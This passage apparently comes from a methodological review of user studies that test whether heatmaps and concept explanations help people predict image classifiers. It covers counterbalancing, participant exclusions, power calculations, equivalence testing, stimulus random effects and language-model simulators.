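Colin and colleagues used a between-participant design, in which each person takes part in only one condition. In a within-participant design, each person goes through several conditions, and the researchers compare that person's scores across them. An observant person tends to do well in every condition, so differences between people largely cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. Borowski and colleagues chose this design for that reason. Their first experiment used only ten people to compare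 synthetic images, photographs and no reference images.

The drawback is carry-over, where what people learn in one condition helps them in the next. Suppose each person takes the husky-and-wolf test twice, once with maps and once without, using different photographs each time. Someone who starts with the maps and discovers that snow means "wolf" will still know this in the round without maps, so that round no longer measures what people can learn from the outputs alone.

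Alternating the order of the conditions doesn't remove the bias if people remember what they learned from the maps. Suppose people score 62% without maps and 82% with them, close to the Grad-CAM results, and nobody forgets the rule. Those who start without maps score 62% and then 82%, while those who start with maps score 82% both times. The average without maps is then 72%, so the maps seem to add 10 points instead of 20. Alternating the order works only if each condition helps the other about equally. Researchers could analyse just the first round, but that makes the study between-participant and discards half the data.

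Carry-over matters less when every trial has its own rule. Within each block, Borowski and colleagues asked about a different unit on each trial, so knowing that one unit responds to stripes wouldn't help with another that responds to ears. However, the same 45 units appeared in every condition of the first experiment, with new test photographs. A participant who remembered a unit from the photograph block could have used that knowledge in the synthetic block, though probably few people remembered many of the 45.

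Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated this comparison online with a between-participant design. They gave the trials that one lab participant had seen to 13 online workers in each condition, 260 people in all. Participants were again more accurate with photographs (84%) than with synthetic images (65%), and the gap was about twice as large as in the lab. Carry-over may have narrowed the gap in the lab, but the online experiment also used fewer units and gave each person only nine main trials, so the cause is unclear.

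Some studies mix the two designs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tested a new way of making synthetic images. Each person saw one kind of synthetic image or none, but answered questions about all three networks. There were 19 object classes with three photographs each. The researchers randomised which photograph went with which network, so nobody saw a photograph twice, but everyone saw each class three times. A participant who had seen a clear synthetic peacock from one network might recognise a murky one from another, which would make the networks seem more alike than they are. The comparison between kinds of synthetic image avoids this problem because nobody saw more than one kind.

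### A worked scheme

Consider a between-participant experiment with one group that studies Grad-CAM maps and another that studies no maps. The researchers have two sets of photographs, A and B, each balanced for the classifier's outputs and errors. Half of each group studies A and takes the test on B, and the other half does the reverse. The researchers also vary which output people study first and which side of the screen the "wolf" button is on. This gives eight versions:

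| Version | Study set | Test set | Output studied first | Side of the "wolf" button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Husky | Left |
| 2 | A | B | Husky | Right |
| 3 | A | B | Wolf | Left |
| 4 | A | B | Wolf | Right |
| 5 | B | A | Husky | Left |
| 6 | B | A | Husky | Right |
| 7 | B | A | Wolf | Left |
| 8 | B | A | Wolf | Right |

A computer assigns each new participant at random to a group and a version, with quotas so that both groups receive every version equally often. Each group therefore needs a multiple of eight people.

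Suppose that, without explanations, people score 65% on set B and 55% on set A. If the map group took its test on B and the baseline group on A, useless maps would have a Utility of 65/55, or 1.18. Testing both groups on the same set would prevent this even without a swap. The swap guards against results that depend on one particular split of the photographs, perhaps because the maps for set A are unusually clear. It can't show why one version is harder than another. People who study A and take the test on B might do well because they learned more from A or because B is easier, and finding out which would require more sets.

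If everyone studied the "husky" outputs first, they would remember the "wolf" outputs better during the test. Better predictions of "wolf" might then reflect memory rather than the classifier's behaviour. A reservoir of the latest five examples would make this worse, because it would show only "wolf" outputs. Shuffling the outputs together during study also avoids the problem.

Button position matters because people who are guessing may prefer one side. If they press the right-hand button 60% of the time and "wolf" is always on the right, they will correctly predict 60% of the "wolf" outputs and 40% of the "husky" ones. Their overall accuracy is still 50%, since the outputs are balanced, but they seem to understand "wolf" better than "husky".

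These effects become more serious if the two groups receive different mixtures of versions, because they can then be mistaken for effects of the maps. Random assignment deals with causes that the researchers haven't thought of. If the first forty people to sign up all saw maps and the next forty didn't, the groups might differ in enthusiasm or in the time of day they took part.

### Identical images or different ones?

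Hase and Bansal gave everyone who worked on a given dataset the same items. This stops image difficulty from favouring one explanation method, but a few unusual items could affect the results for every method. Borowski and colleagues gave each participant different photographs so that their findings would depend less on single images, and they acknowledge that this made the scores more variable.

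A good compromise is to use several image sets and give every set to every condition, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with ten sets in their main experiment. Colin and colleagues could similarly have separated learning from image difficulty by rotating their image sets through the three sessions.

Shen and Huang's first experiment used mostly the same workers in both conditions but different images in each. Workers' experience in one condition could therefore have affected their answers in the other, and differences between the images could have affected the comparison.

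Alqaraawi and colleagues had half of their participants start with cats and half with horses. If everyone had seen the two classes in the same order, any difference in results between them could have been due to practice or fatigue.

Counterbalancing gets complicated when more than one thing is rotated, as in the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues. They compared four ways of presenting the reference images, which differed in the number of images and in whether they included some that activate the unit very weakly. Across every four participants, each presentation was paired once with each block of units. But two of the presentations always came first or last, and the other two always came in the middle. All four had the same average position, so steady improvement over the session would affect them equally on average. A sudden improvement after the first block, however, would disadvantage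 only the two that sometimes came first.

The participant counts didn't fit the counterbalancing scheme either. Of the 13 people in the larger group, eight saw photographs before synthetic images and five saw them after. If practice helps, this imbalance slightly favoured the synthetic images, but participants still did worse with them.

### A large crowdsourced experiment

In their main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 12,000 trials from 323 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and the two lead researchers. Participants predicted which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a single unit more, rather than what a classifier would output. The researchers placed the covering square where it lowered the unit's activation most on one copy and least on the other.

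Each worker was in one of five conditions. In four conditions, workers saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and in the fifth they saw none. The references were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most, depending on the condition. Every worker answered three catch trials and 18 main trials, one for each of 18 units spread over nine layers of the network. Each of the ten image sets went to five workers per condition, for 250 workers in total.

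Each worker saw the trials in a different random order, but the researchers used the same set of orders in every condition. They also randomised which side the correct answer appeared on, and made workers click a central button after each trial so that the cursor would not start nearer to one option.

The kind of reference made no significant difference to accuracy. All four groups with references scored only six or seven percentage points higher than the 60% scored without them. For most units, accuracy was at or just above chance, and it tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

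There is evidence that carelessness did not cause these low scores. Workers agreed with one another more often than they would by chance. The two lead researchers also answered every trial in every condition, and they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, even though they saw the same pairs of images repeatedly.

The groups may have differed in more than their reference images. The task without references was shorter, so it paid $0.70 instead of $1.95. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, so the two rates may have attracted different people if workers could see the pay in advance. Fel and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random, but told the control group that it would see no examples and shouldn't worry about this. People who know they are in the control group may try less hard. Giving the control group uninformative images would avoid this.

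Colin and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues wanted others to be able to reuse their existing groups. Fel and colleagues borrowed the task but still needed their own control group. When they used the original method to place the squares on their own photographs, pilot participants who saw no synthetic images were right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often covered only background. They moved that square onto an object to make the task harder. A baseline measured on one set of images may therefore be useless for another.

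### Screening before and after assignment

Some people pass practice trials, quizzes and catch trials by luck. Zimmermann and colleagues required workers who saw reference images to get all four trials in a practice block right within five attempts. Someone who guessed every time would have a 28% chance of passing. The catch trials required two correct answers out of three, which a guesser would get half the time.

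Excluding people before assigning them to groups, rather than after, keeps the comparison fair because the explanations cannot influence who is left, but it narrows the population. Colin and colleagues held their practice session and quiz before assignment, so their results describe people who can already infer a rule from heatmaps and who understand that the AI makes mistakes. Heatmaps may well be less useful to everyone else.

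Excluding people after assignment can make the groups differ. Suppose explanations are useless and each group contains thirty attentive people who score 62% and ten who guess and score 50%. Both groups average 59%. If screening removes all ten guessers from the group with explanations but none from the baseline group, the averages become 62% and 59%, and the explanations appear to add three percentage points.

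Zimmermann and colleagues screened workers after assigning them to conditions, and the screening differed between conditions. Workers without reference images did not have to pass the practice trials, which had no obvious answer without references. If a fifth of that group had been guessing, the rest would have averaged 62.5%, and the advantage of synthetic images would have been 4.5 points instead of 7. That is probably too pessimistic, because catch trials should have removed about half of any guessers. Of the 323 workers, 73 do not appear in the analysis. When a worker failed the checks, the researchers posted the task again to keep five people on every image set in every condition. This preserved the counterbalancing but did not correct the uneven screening.

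Colin and colleagues report 1,150 participants on their project page, but in their paper they analyse 723 (242 for huskies and wolves, 240 for leaves and 241 for foxes), which leaves out 427 people, or 37%. They don't report in either place how many people failed at each stage or in each group. The exclusions did not bias the comparison if nearly all of these people failed the practice session or the quiz, but they could have if many failed the catch trials and some groups lost more people than others. Group sizes alone would not reveal uneven losses, because researchers can recruit replacements. The catch trials do seem fair, though, since the answer was on screen in every group and nobody needed a map to find it.

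Excluding people because of their test scores is riskier, since the experiment compares those scores. Fel and colleagues removed 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance, which on 57 trials means about 21 correct answers or fewer. If everyone had been guessing, only about six people would have scored that low, so some of the 17 may have misread the question and picked the image that the network favoured less. Others may have understood the question but followed a wrong rule, which a misleading explanation could lead people to do. Fel and colleagues do not say which groups the 17 came from. If most were in the control group, removing them raised that group's average and made the new synthetic images look less helpful than they were.

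Sixt and colleagues reported exclusions by group, which lets readers judge how the exclusions might have affected the comparison. Researchers can also publish results both for everyone they assigned and for only those who passed the checks. If explanations help only in the screened results, the exclusions may have produced the benefit.

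## How many participants and images are needed?

A person whose true accuracy is 60% will rarely score exactly 60% on a short test. Each participant in the husky-and-wolf test made twenty-one predictions. If these were independent, the standard error of one person's score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{21}} \approx 0.107$$

or nearly 11 percentage points. About a third of such people would therefore score below 49% or above 71%.

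Besides short tests, noise comes from differences in how well people pick up a classifier's rule, and from differences in how easy the photographs are and how much heatmaps help with them. Recruiting more people reduces the noise from short tests and from differences in ability, but not the noise from differences between photographs if everyone sees the same ones.

### More trials or more people?

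We can estimate from the scores that Baer and colleagues report how much of the variation comes from short tests. In the group with fully correct explanations, scores had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. Twenty trials would produce about 10 points of scatter even if everyone were equally able. Since standard deviations combine as squares, real differences between people must account for about 22 points. In the group with the least correct explanations, the standard deviation was 12.5 points, and real differences account for only about 6 because nearly everyone was close to guessing.

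In *Power Contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues recommend considering the number of participants and the number of trials together. They plot statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, against both numbers. A researcher can then see which combinations give the same power and choose the cheapest.

Suppose scores on a 21-trial test average 65%, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. Doubling the test to 42 trials would lower the standard deviation to about 15.8 points, which would improve precision about as much as recruiting 20% more people. Even an endless test would lower it only to about 14.2 points. Extra trials may still add little time, because participants have already completed the instructions, practice and training, but people also get tired.

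### How large must a benefit be?

Baer and colleagues worked out their sample size in advance. They assumed that scores would be spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which gives a standard deviation of $0.60/\sqrt{12} = 0.173$. For two groups of $n$ people with standard deviation $s$, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

$$d = (z_{\alpha} + 0.84)\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

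Here $z_{\alpha}$ is the significance threshold, which is 1.645 for a one-tailed test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% power. With 50 people per group, $d$ is $2.486 \times 0.173 \times 0.2 = 0.086$, or 8.6 points.

A one-tailed test looks for a difference in only one direction. This suited Baer and colleagues, who had predicted that less correct explanations would lower accuracy. Heatmaps could help or mislead people, so a two-tailed test makes more sense for them, and its threshold is 1.96. Colin and colleagues had about thirty people per group and refer readers to their supplement for details of power, but the supplement has none. If their scores varied as much as Baer and colleagues assumed, the detectable differences would be as follows:

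| Design | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50 per group, one-tailed | 8.6 points |
| 30 per group, one-tailed | 11.1 |
| 30 per group, two-tailed | 12.5 |
| 30 per group, two-tailed, corrected for seven comparisons with the baseline | 15.8 |
| 30 per group, two-tailed, corrected for all 28 pairs of groups | about 17 |

The last two rows correct for multiple comparisons. If seven kinds of map were all useless and a researcher ran seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. The chance is somewhat lower if the tests share one baseline group, because their results are then correlated. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Colin and colleagues used Tukey's method, which corrects for comparing every group with every other.

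Grad-CAM's 21-point advantage on huskies and wolves is large enough to be significant in any of these tests. A real benefit of ten points would be significant in about 61% of experiments without a correction, but in only about 21% with Tukey's correction. With that correction, an observed difference must reach about 14 points to be significant, so small studies that find a benefit tend to overestimate it.

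Baer and colleagues did not correct for their five planned comparisons, reasoning that each addressed a separate question. A Bonferroni correction would not have changed their conclusions. Someone who tests six attribution methods to see whether any of them works has a weaker case for skipping the correction, because each extra method adds another chance that one will appear to work by luck.

The number of participants needed also depends on the assumed standard deviation. Scores in the two groups with the most correct explanations varied more than Baer and colleagues had planned for, so the smallest detectable difference between those groups was about 10.3 points instead of 8.6. A small pilot study can give a better estimate of the standard deviation, although an estimate from ten or twenty people is still imprecise.

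### A puzzling effect size

Researchers often plan a new study around the effect size in an old one. For huskies and wolves, Colin and colleagues report $F(7,234) = 9.19$ and $\eta^2 = 0.089$. The $F$ statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and $\eta^2$ is the share of all the variation that the groups account for. If each person contributes one score to an ordinary one-way analysis, then

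$$\eta^2 = \frac{7 \times 9.19}{7 \times 9.19 + 234} \approx 0.22$$

This is more than twice the published figure. The leaf experiment has the same discrepancy. Its $F(7,232) = 4.29$ implies an $\eta^2$ of 0.11, but the paper reports 0.042.

A typing error is unlikely to have affected both. The analysis may have kept each person's three session scores separate, which would add variation between sessions to the total and make the groups' share smaller. This is a guess, because the description of Colin and colleagues' software package does not mention the statistical model. The differences between groups are significant whichever $\eta^2$ is right, because significance depends on $F$.

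The discrepancy affects how many people a similar experiment with eight groups would recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting some difference among the groups, a standard one-way calculation gives about 20 people per group with 0.089 and about eight with 0.22. Both sample sizes assume an effect as large as the one with huskies and wolves, and neither would be enough to tell two similar attribution methods apart.

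### When is a null result evidence of no benefit?

A non-significant result may mean that heatmaps don't help, or that the study was too small to show that they do. Baer and colleagues planned for this by pairing each ordinary test with a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the data can rule out a loss larger than some chosen margin. They set the margin $\Delta$ at ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 trials. If $d$ is the difference in accuracy, negative for a loss, the test statistic is

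$$t_{\Delta} = \frac{d + \Delta}{\text{standard error of } d}$$

Accuracy was 1.9 points lower with 55% correct explanations than with 70%, with a standard error of about 2.6. This gives a $t_{\Delta}$ of about 3.1, which rules out a loss of ten points. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% correct explanations than with 100%, with a standard error of 4.2, so $t_{\Delta}$ was only about 0.8. The ordinary test found no significant difference for either pair, but only the comparison between 55% and 70% is good evidence that any loss was small.

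The two tests together have four possible outcomes, which Baer and colleagues label like this:

| | Loss of 10 points ruled out | Loss of 10 points not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Significant loss | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| No significant loss | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

"Meaningful reduction" is too strong a term for the drop between 85% and 70% correct explanations, which was 8.1 points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 14.2. The data show a loss, but not that it was larger than the margin.

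An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out both a benefit and a harm larger than the margin. At the 5% level, two groups count as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. On the fox photographs, where none of the maps significantly helped, the plain gradient had a Utility of 1.00, which means no difference from the baseline. With the same assumed standard deviation, the 90% interval extends about 7.3 points either side of zero. This would rule out a ten-point benefit, but not a five-point one. Grad-CAM scored about six points below the baseline, so its interval runs from roughly −13 to +1. A five-point benefit is therefore unlikely, but a fairly serious harm is possible.

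The fox result is therefore better evidence against large benefits than "not significant" suggests, at least for these two methods and these photographs. The intervals were so informative partly by luck. If a map makes no difference, an experiment with 30 people per group has only about a 45% chance of showing equivalence within ten points. Raising that chance to 80% requires 52 people per group, or about 205 if the margin is five points.

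Researchers have to base the margin on how big a benefit they judge worth having, and they should set it before they see the data. Otherwise they can choose a margin just wide enough to fit their result.

### Why more people cannot make up for few images

All of these calculations treat the test photographs as the only ones that matter, but researchers run a husky-and-wolf test to learn about more than its twenty-one photographs. The psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language research for the same problem in 1973. Researchers would test a few dozen words on many people, find a significant difference and draw a conclusion about words in general, even though a different sample of words might have produced a different result. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists were making the same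 mistake with stimuli such as photographs of faces.

Testing both groups on the same photographs does not solve this, because heatmaps may teach people something that helps a great deal with one photograph and not at all with another. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of this benefit across photographs, $M$ the number of test photographs and $n$ the number of people per group. The standard error of the average benefit is then roughly

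$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{M}}$$

Adding participants shrinks only the left-hand term. The table shows what happens if $s$ is 17.3 points and $\tau$ is 15. The 15 is invented but plausible. The explanations tested by Yang and colleagues raised accuracy by about 11 points on the classifier's errors and lowered it by about 6 on its correct outputs. In a balanced test, that would give a $\tau$ of about 9 before counting any other differences between photographs.

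| People per group | Test photographs | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 15.5 points |
| 120 | 21 | 11.1 |
| Unlimited | 21 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 84 | 13.3 |
| 120 | 84 | 7.8 |

A study with 120 people and 84 photographs can detect a smaller benefit than a study with 21 photographs and any number of people. The test stays the same length for each person if the 84 photographs are split into four sets of 21 and each person sees one set.

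Ignoring variation between photographs also produces false positives, and recruiting more people makes this worse. Suppose that maps have no benefit on average across all husky and wolf photographs, but happen to help slightly with the 21 in the test. That small benefit will be statistically significant if enough people take part. Given the numbers above, an ordinary comparison of group averages would give a false positive about 11% of the time with 30 people per group, 27% with 120 and 65% with 1,000.

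Treating photographs as fixed is fine if the conclusion is only about those photographs. The same is true of classes and classifiers.

### Two ways to include the images

*Mixed-effects logistic regression* analyses each answer separately instead of averaging them. For person $i$ and photograph $j$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_i + u_i + v_j + w_j E_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct prediction and $E_i$ is 1 for people who studied explanations and 0 for everyone else. The term $u_i$ allows for the person's ability, $v_j$ for how easy the photograph is, and $w_j$ for how much more or less the explanations help with that photograph than usual. The model treats all three as random draws, so its estimate of the typical benefit, $\beta_1$, comes with an uncertainty that reflects both the sample of people and the sample of photographs. Leaving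 out $w_j$ would bring Clark's problem back, even though the model would still appear to account for photographs through $v_j$.

The benefit $\beta_1$ is in log-odds, so its effect on accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. A $\beta_1$ of 0.44 raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, but from 90% to only about 93%. With very few photographs, the model cannot estimate the spread of $w_j$ well.

No simple formula gives the power of such a design. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 paper on language-processing experiments, recommends simulation when standard formulas do not fit. For a heatmap study, the researcher would choose plausible values for the benefit and for how much results vary across people and photographs, simulate a thousand experiments, and analyse each one with the planned model. The share of experiments that show a significant benefit is the estimated power. Repeating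 this with different numbers of people and photographs shows whether extra money would be better spent on more people or more photographs.

Hase and Bansal used a *bootstrap*, which needs fewer assumptions. A computer draws a random sample of the participants, allowing repeats, and does the same with the test items. It then recalculates the change in accuracy from those people's answers to those items. The spread of the results over many draws gives the confidence interval. An effect that depends on one or two unusual people or items will vary a lot from draw to draw, so its interval will be wide.

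Hase and Bansal note that their intervals were wide partly because everyone working on a dataset saw the same items, so each new participant added less information. But the intervals may still have been too narrow, because their 39 user tests covered ten combinations of dataset and method, or about four tests each. A bootstrap from four people understates the standard error due to differences between people by about 13%, because it measures spread around the sample's average instead of the true average. LIME's gain on income records comes from roughly four people, so its statistical significance is less certain than it looks.

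### Can language models stand in for people?

Adequate samples of people and images are expensive, especially when there are many methods to compare. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues used language models as simulated participants, or simulators. The simulators had to predict the outputs of text classifiers that, for example, guessed a person's occupation from a short biography or the emotion in a tweet. The explanations listed concepts the classifier used, each described by a few words, with plus and minus signs for their importance.

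In a typical prompt, Poché and colleagues described the task and its main concepts, showed the language model 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and asked it to predict the outputs for 20 more. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts. They ran more than 23,000 such tests on GPT-4o-mini for about $7 in total, whereas Colin and colleagues paid about $50 for each test of one attribution method. Poché and colleagues then ran 960 tests each on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

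The three simulators ranked the explanations similarly. Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the classifier's internal activity into parts that add up without cancelling, came first with all three. Giving no explanation ranked sixth or seventh out of seven. With GPT-4o-mini, however, explanations raised accuracy only when the researchers hid the class names, which kept it from simply classifying the texts itself.

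Poché and colleagues did not check these rankings against people. They cite an earlier study in which results from language models correlated with human results, but acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank these methods the same way. Running GPT-4o-mini thousands of times doesn't help with this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how that one model responds. The agreement between three models is somewhat better evidence, though they may have learned from similar text and share tendencies that people lack.

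*ConSim*'s simulators read lists of words, while a simulator for image heatmaps would have to see where a coloured overlay falls, compare several pictures and infer a rule. It would also need to fail in the same ways as people. A language model can keep all 20 examples in view and doesn't get bored, so it might predict the classifier well from a cluttered map that people give up on. Newer, more capable models might be worse stand-ins for people because they may find rules that people miss.

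Researchers could test an image simulator by giving it the same husky, leaf and fox photographs that Colin and colleagues used. But those experiments compared only six attribution methods, and with so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant. Noise in the human scores would make that hard even for a good simulator. The simulator's training data may also include the published results, so new photographs and new human data would be more convincing.

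Poché and colleagues see simulators as a cheap approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for, not as a replacement for people. With 240 people in eight groups, a researcher comparing seven kinds of map with a baseline can reliably detect differences of about 15.8 points, ignoring variation between photographs. If a simulator narrowed the seven maps down to two, the same 240 people would form three groups of 80, and the detectable difference would fall to about 8.4 points. However, this screening might discard a map that helps people but not language models. Researchers could guard against this by also testing people on one or two of the maps that the simulator ranked low.

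## What have these experiments found about image explanations?

Heatmaps have helped people predict a classifier on some sets of images but not on others, and the best method varies between sets. The table gives Colin and colleagues' results for six attribution methods. The first number is the method's Utility, and the number in brackets is its group's average accuracy minus the baseline group's, in percentage points. Bold marks the methods that significantly beat the baseline.

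| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** (+20.9) | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.90 (−6.3) |
| Occlusion | **1.22** (+13.3) | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.92 (−4.5) |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** (+12.4) | **1.13** (+9.8) | 0.93 (−4.4) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 (+9.5) | **1.11** (+8.3) | 0.98 (−1.3) |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 (+4.0) | **1.13** (+9.6) | 1.00 (+0.1) |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 (+4.1) | 1.05 (+4.5) | 0.95 (−3.2) |

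Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the six methods, and it was the only one to beat the baseline significantly on two sets of images. But the evidence for preferring it to Grad-CAM is weak. Grad-CAM's average lead over the baseline across those two sets was 14 points, compared with 11 for SmoothGrad. On leaves, Grad-CAM's lead was not significant, but it was less than a point smaller than Integrated Gradients' lead, which was.

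The precision of these averages can be estimated roughly from the published $F$ statistics, which imply that the standard deviation among people in the same group was about 14 points on huskies, 10 on leaves and 11 on foxes. Baer and colleagues assumed 17.3 points when planning their own study, so these experiments were somewhat more sensitive than that assumption suggests. With thirty people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 3.7 points on huskies and 2.5 on leaves.

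### Coarse cues and fine details

The plain gradient was among the worst methods on huskies and among the best on leaves. In an appendix, Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the cue explains this. On huskies, the cue was the background, which a gradient map breaks into scattered dots. People may not be able to tell from these dots whether the classifier uses the whole snowfield or some combination of small spots. SmoothGrad averages away much of the noise, which fits its higher score. The leaf classifier seems to have relied on the veins or the edge of the leaf. A gradient map shows details of that size well, so there was little for smoothing to improve.

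The leaf results hardly support the other half of this account, which is that Grad-CAM and occlusion maps are too coarse to show a fine cue well (the occlusion patches, for example, were a tenth of the image's size). On leaves, people with gradient maps scored 84.8% and people with Grad-CAM maps 82.6%, a gap of less than one standard error. There is good evidence that gradient maps are bad at showing a coarse cue, since people with Grad-CAM maps scored nearly 17 points higher than people with gradient maps on huskies.

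Gradient × Input doesn't fit well either, because its maps are as detailed as the plain gradient's but it had the smallest lead on leaves. Colin and colleagues also say people seemed to need more time to pick up details from coarse maps. The occlusion group did start slowly, with 78.8% after five leaves, but the Grad-CAM group was already at 81.9%, close to the gradient group's 83.2%.

### Where the classifier looks and what it uses there

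Detailed and coarse maps both failed on the foxes, so the size of the cue can't explain that failure. Colin and colleagues propose that heatmaps are inherently limited because they show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which feature of that part. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the classifier might be responding to whether they are pointed or round, or to how broad they are at the base. This matters a great deal when the maps for both classes highlight ears, but little when the highlighted regions look different, as snow and grass do.

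To test the idea, the researchers cut out the patches that each method rated most important and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, which compares a trained network's responses to two images and approximates people's judgements of similarity. The fox patches looked more alike on average than the others, and in all three sets, methods with more similar patches tended to have lower Utility. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores, with six methods in each set.

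| | Similarity of the patches | Utility | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.24 to 0.31 | 1.06 to 1.34 | −0.97 |
| Leaves | 0.28 to 0.44 | 1.05 to 1.13 | −0.62 |
| Foxes | 0.38 to 0.41 | 0.90 to 1.00 | −0.31 |
| All eighteen scores | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.90 to 1.34 | −0.76 |

The overall correlation looks strong largely because of differences between three sets of images, which also differ in other ways. With only six methods, a correlation within one set must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the correlation in the husky set does.

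The husky correlation may reflect only where a map points, not "what" it shows. A map that highlights the background shows snow for one class and grass for the other, while a map that highlights the animals shows fur for both. A low similarity score may therefore mean only that the map highlights the right place, the background.

Colin and colleagues also suggest that maps might stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but one of their results counts against this. On leaves, the patches from Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, higher than any score for the foxes, yet those maps significantly helped people.

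The experiment by Sixt and colleagues gives better evidence of the problem Colin and colleagues describe. Some participants could not tell whether a highlighted animal's colour or its shape was responsible for the classifier's prediction. This doesn't establish that the same problem caused the failure with foxes.

The failure doesn't seem to be due to inaccurate maps. Colin and colleagues measured accuracy automatically by removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. The fox maps did no worse on this test than the others, and some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful to people. Two other automatic measures were no better at predicting Utility.

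### Adding the "what"

If heatmaps fail because they leave out the "what", an explanation that supplies it should do better. *CRAFT* introduces a method of the same name that tries to supply it with *concepts*, recurring visual patterns in the classifier's internal activity. The method collects images that the classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and records how the network responds to each crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then splits these responses into a small number of concepts. People see each concept as a set of the crops in which it is strongest. To estimate each concept's importance, CRAFT randomly varies the strength of the concepts and measures how much the output changes with each one. It can also draw a separate heatmap for each concept.

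In the paper's example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap highlights part of the picture without explaining the mistake. CRAFT links the astronaut's trousers to a concept that looks like ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

The researchers tested three kinds of concept explanation with the same protocol and the same images as Colin and colleagues. One group saw CRAFT's concepts together with their heatmaps, and another saw the concepts alone. The last group saw concepts from ACE, an older method that divides images into segments and groups similar segments together. After screening, each group had between 22 and 32 people. (The paper gives a total of 84 for huskies, but its three groups add up to 76.)

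On huskies and wolves, the full version of CRAFT had a Utility of 1.53. People who studied it correctly predicted 94.5% of the outputs, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM. Those who saw the concepts without heatmaps predicted 84.8%, so showing where the concepts appeared added nearly ten points. On leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and SmoothGrad 1.13, a difference of about one point of accuracy that could easily be chance.

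The foxes are the most important test because they led to the hypothesis. CRAFT scored 0.87 on them with heatmaps and 0.88 without, lower than every attribution method. ACE scored 0.78. The ACE group was right 47.0% of the time, about 13 points below the baseline, a gap too large to plausibly be chance unless the later participants were less able. CRAFT therefore helped most on images where ordinary maps had already worked. It did not help on the foxes, where ordinary maps were supposed to fail because they don't show what the classifier is using.

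This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since CRAFT may not convey the "what" clearly enough. In a separate experiment, 73 volunteers picked out which of five crops belonged to a different concept. People who worked in machine learning were right 70% of the time and others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting concepts into narrower ones raised these figures to 75% and 67%, though only the increase for people outside machine learning was significant. The concepts were clearly recognisable, but people without expertise were still wrong a third of the time with the narrower ones, and telling two species of fox apart might require even finer distinctions.

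Another possibility is that the fox classifier has no rule that people could learn from fifteen photographs, however good the explanation. Fel, who worked on both sets of experiments, considers something similar in a doctoral thesis, where he proposes that heatmaps reveal too little and that classifiers also need to reason more like people. Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations and found that they adopted more human strategies and became more accurate. Repeating the fox experiment with one of these networks would be a good way to test whether people can also predict them more easily.

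### A second team gets different results

Geng and colleagues used the protocol to test their own method, VisionLogic. It finds the smallest set of internal features that can reproduce the classifier's output, taking the largest contributions first. For each feature, it then blurs larger and larger regions of the image until the feature switches off, and draws boxes around that region. The researchers also retested ACE and CRAFT with new participants and a new baseline group. The next table compares their results with the earlier ones, with accuracy in the first row and Utility in the others.

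| | Huskies, earlier | Huskies, new | Leaves, earlier | Otters and beavers, new | Foxes, earlier | Foxes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 61.6% | 68.2% | 75.2% | 89.0% | 59.9% | 85.7% |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 0.89 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | – | 1.25 | – | 1.10 | – | 0.98 |

On huskies and wolves, the VisionLogic group was significantly more accurate than every other group, scoring 17 points above the baseline. On otters and beavers, it was significantly more accurate than the ACE and CRAFT groups but not the baseline group ($p$ = 0.16). That $p$-value is corrected for comparing all ten pairs of groups, and would be about 0.016 without the correction. Since the baseline group was already right 89% of the time, leaving little room for improvement, a real benefit seems quite likely.

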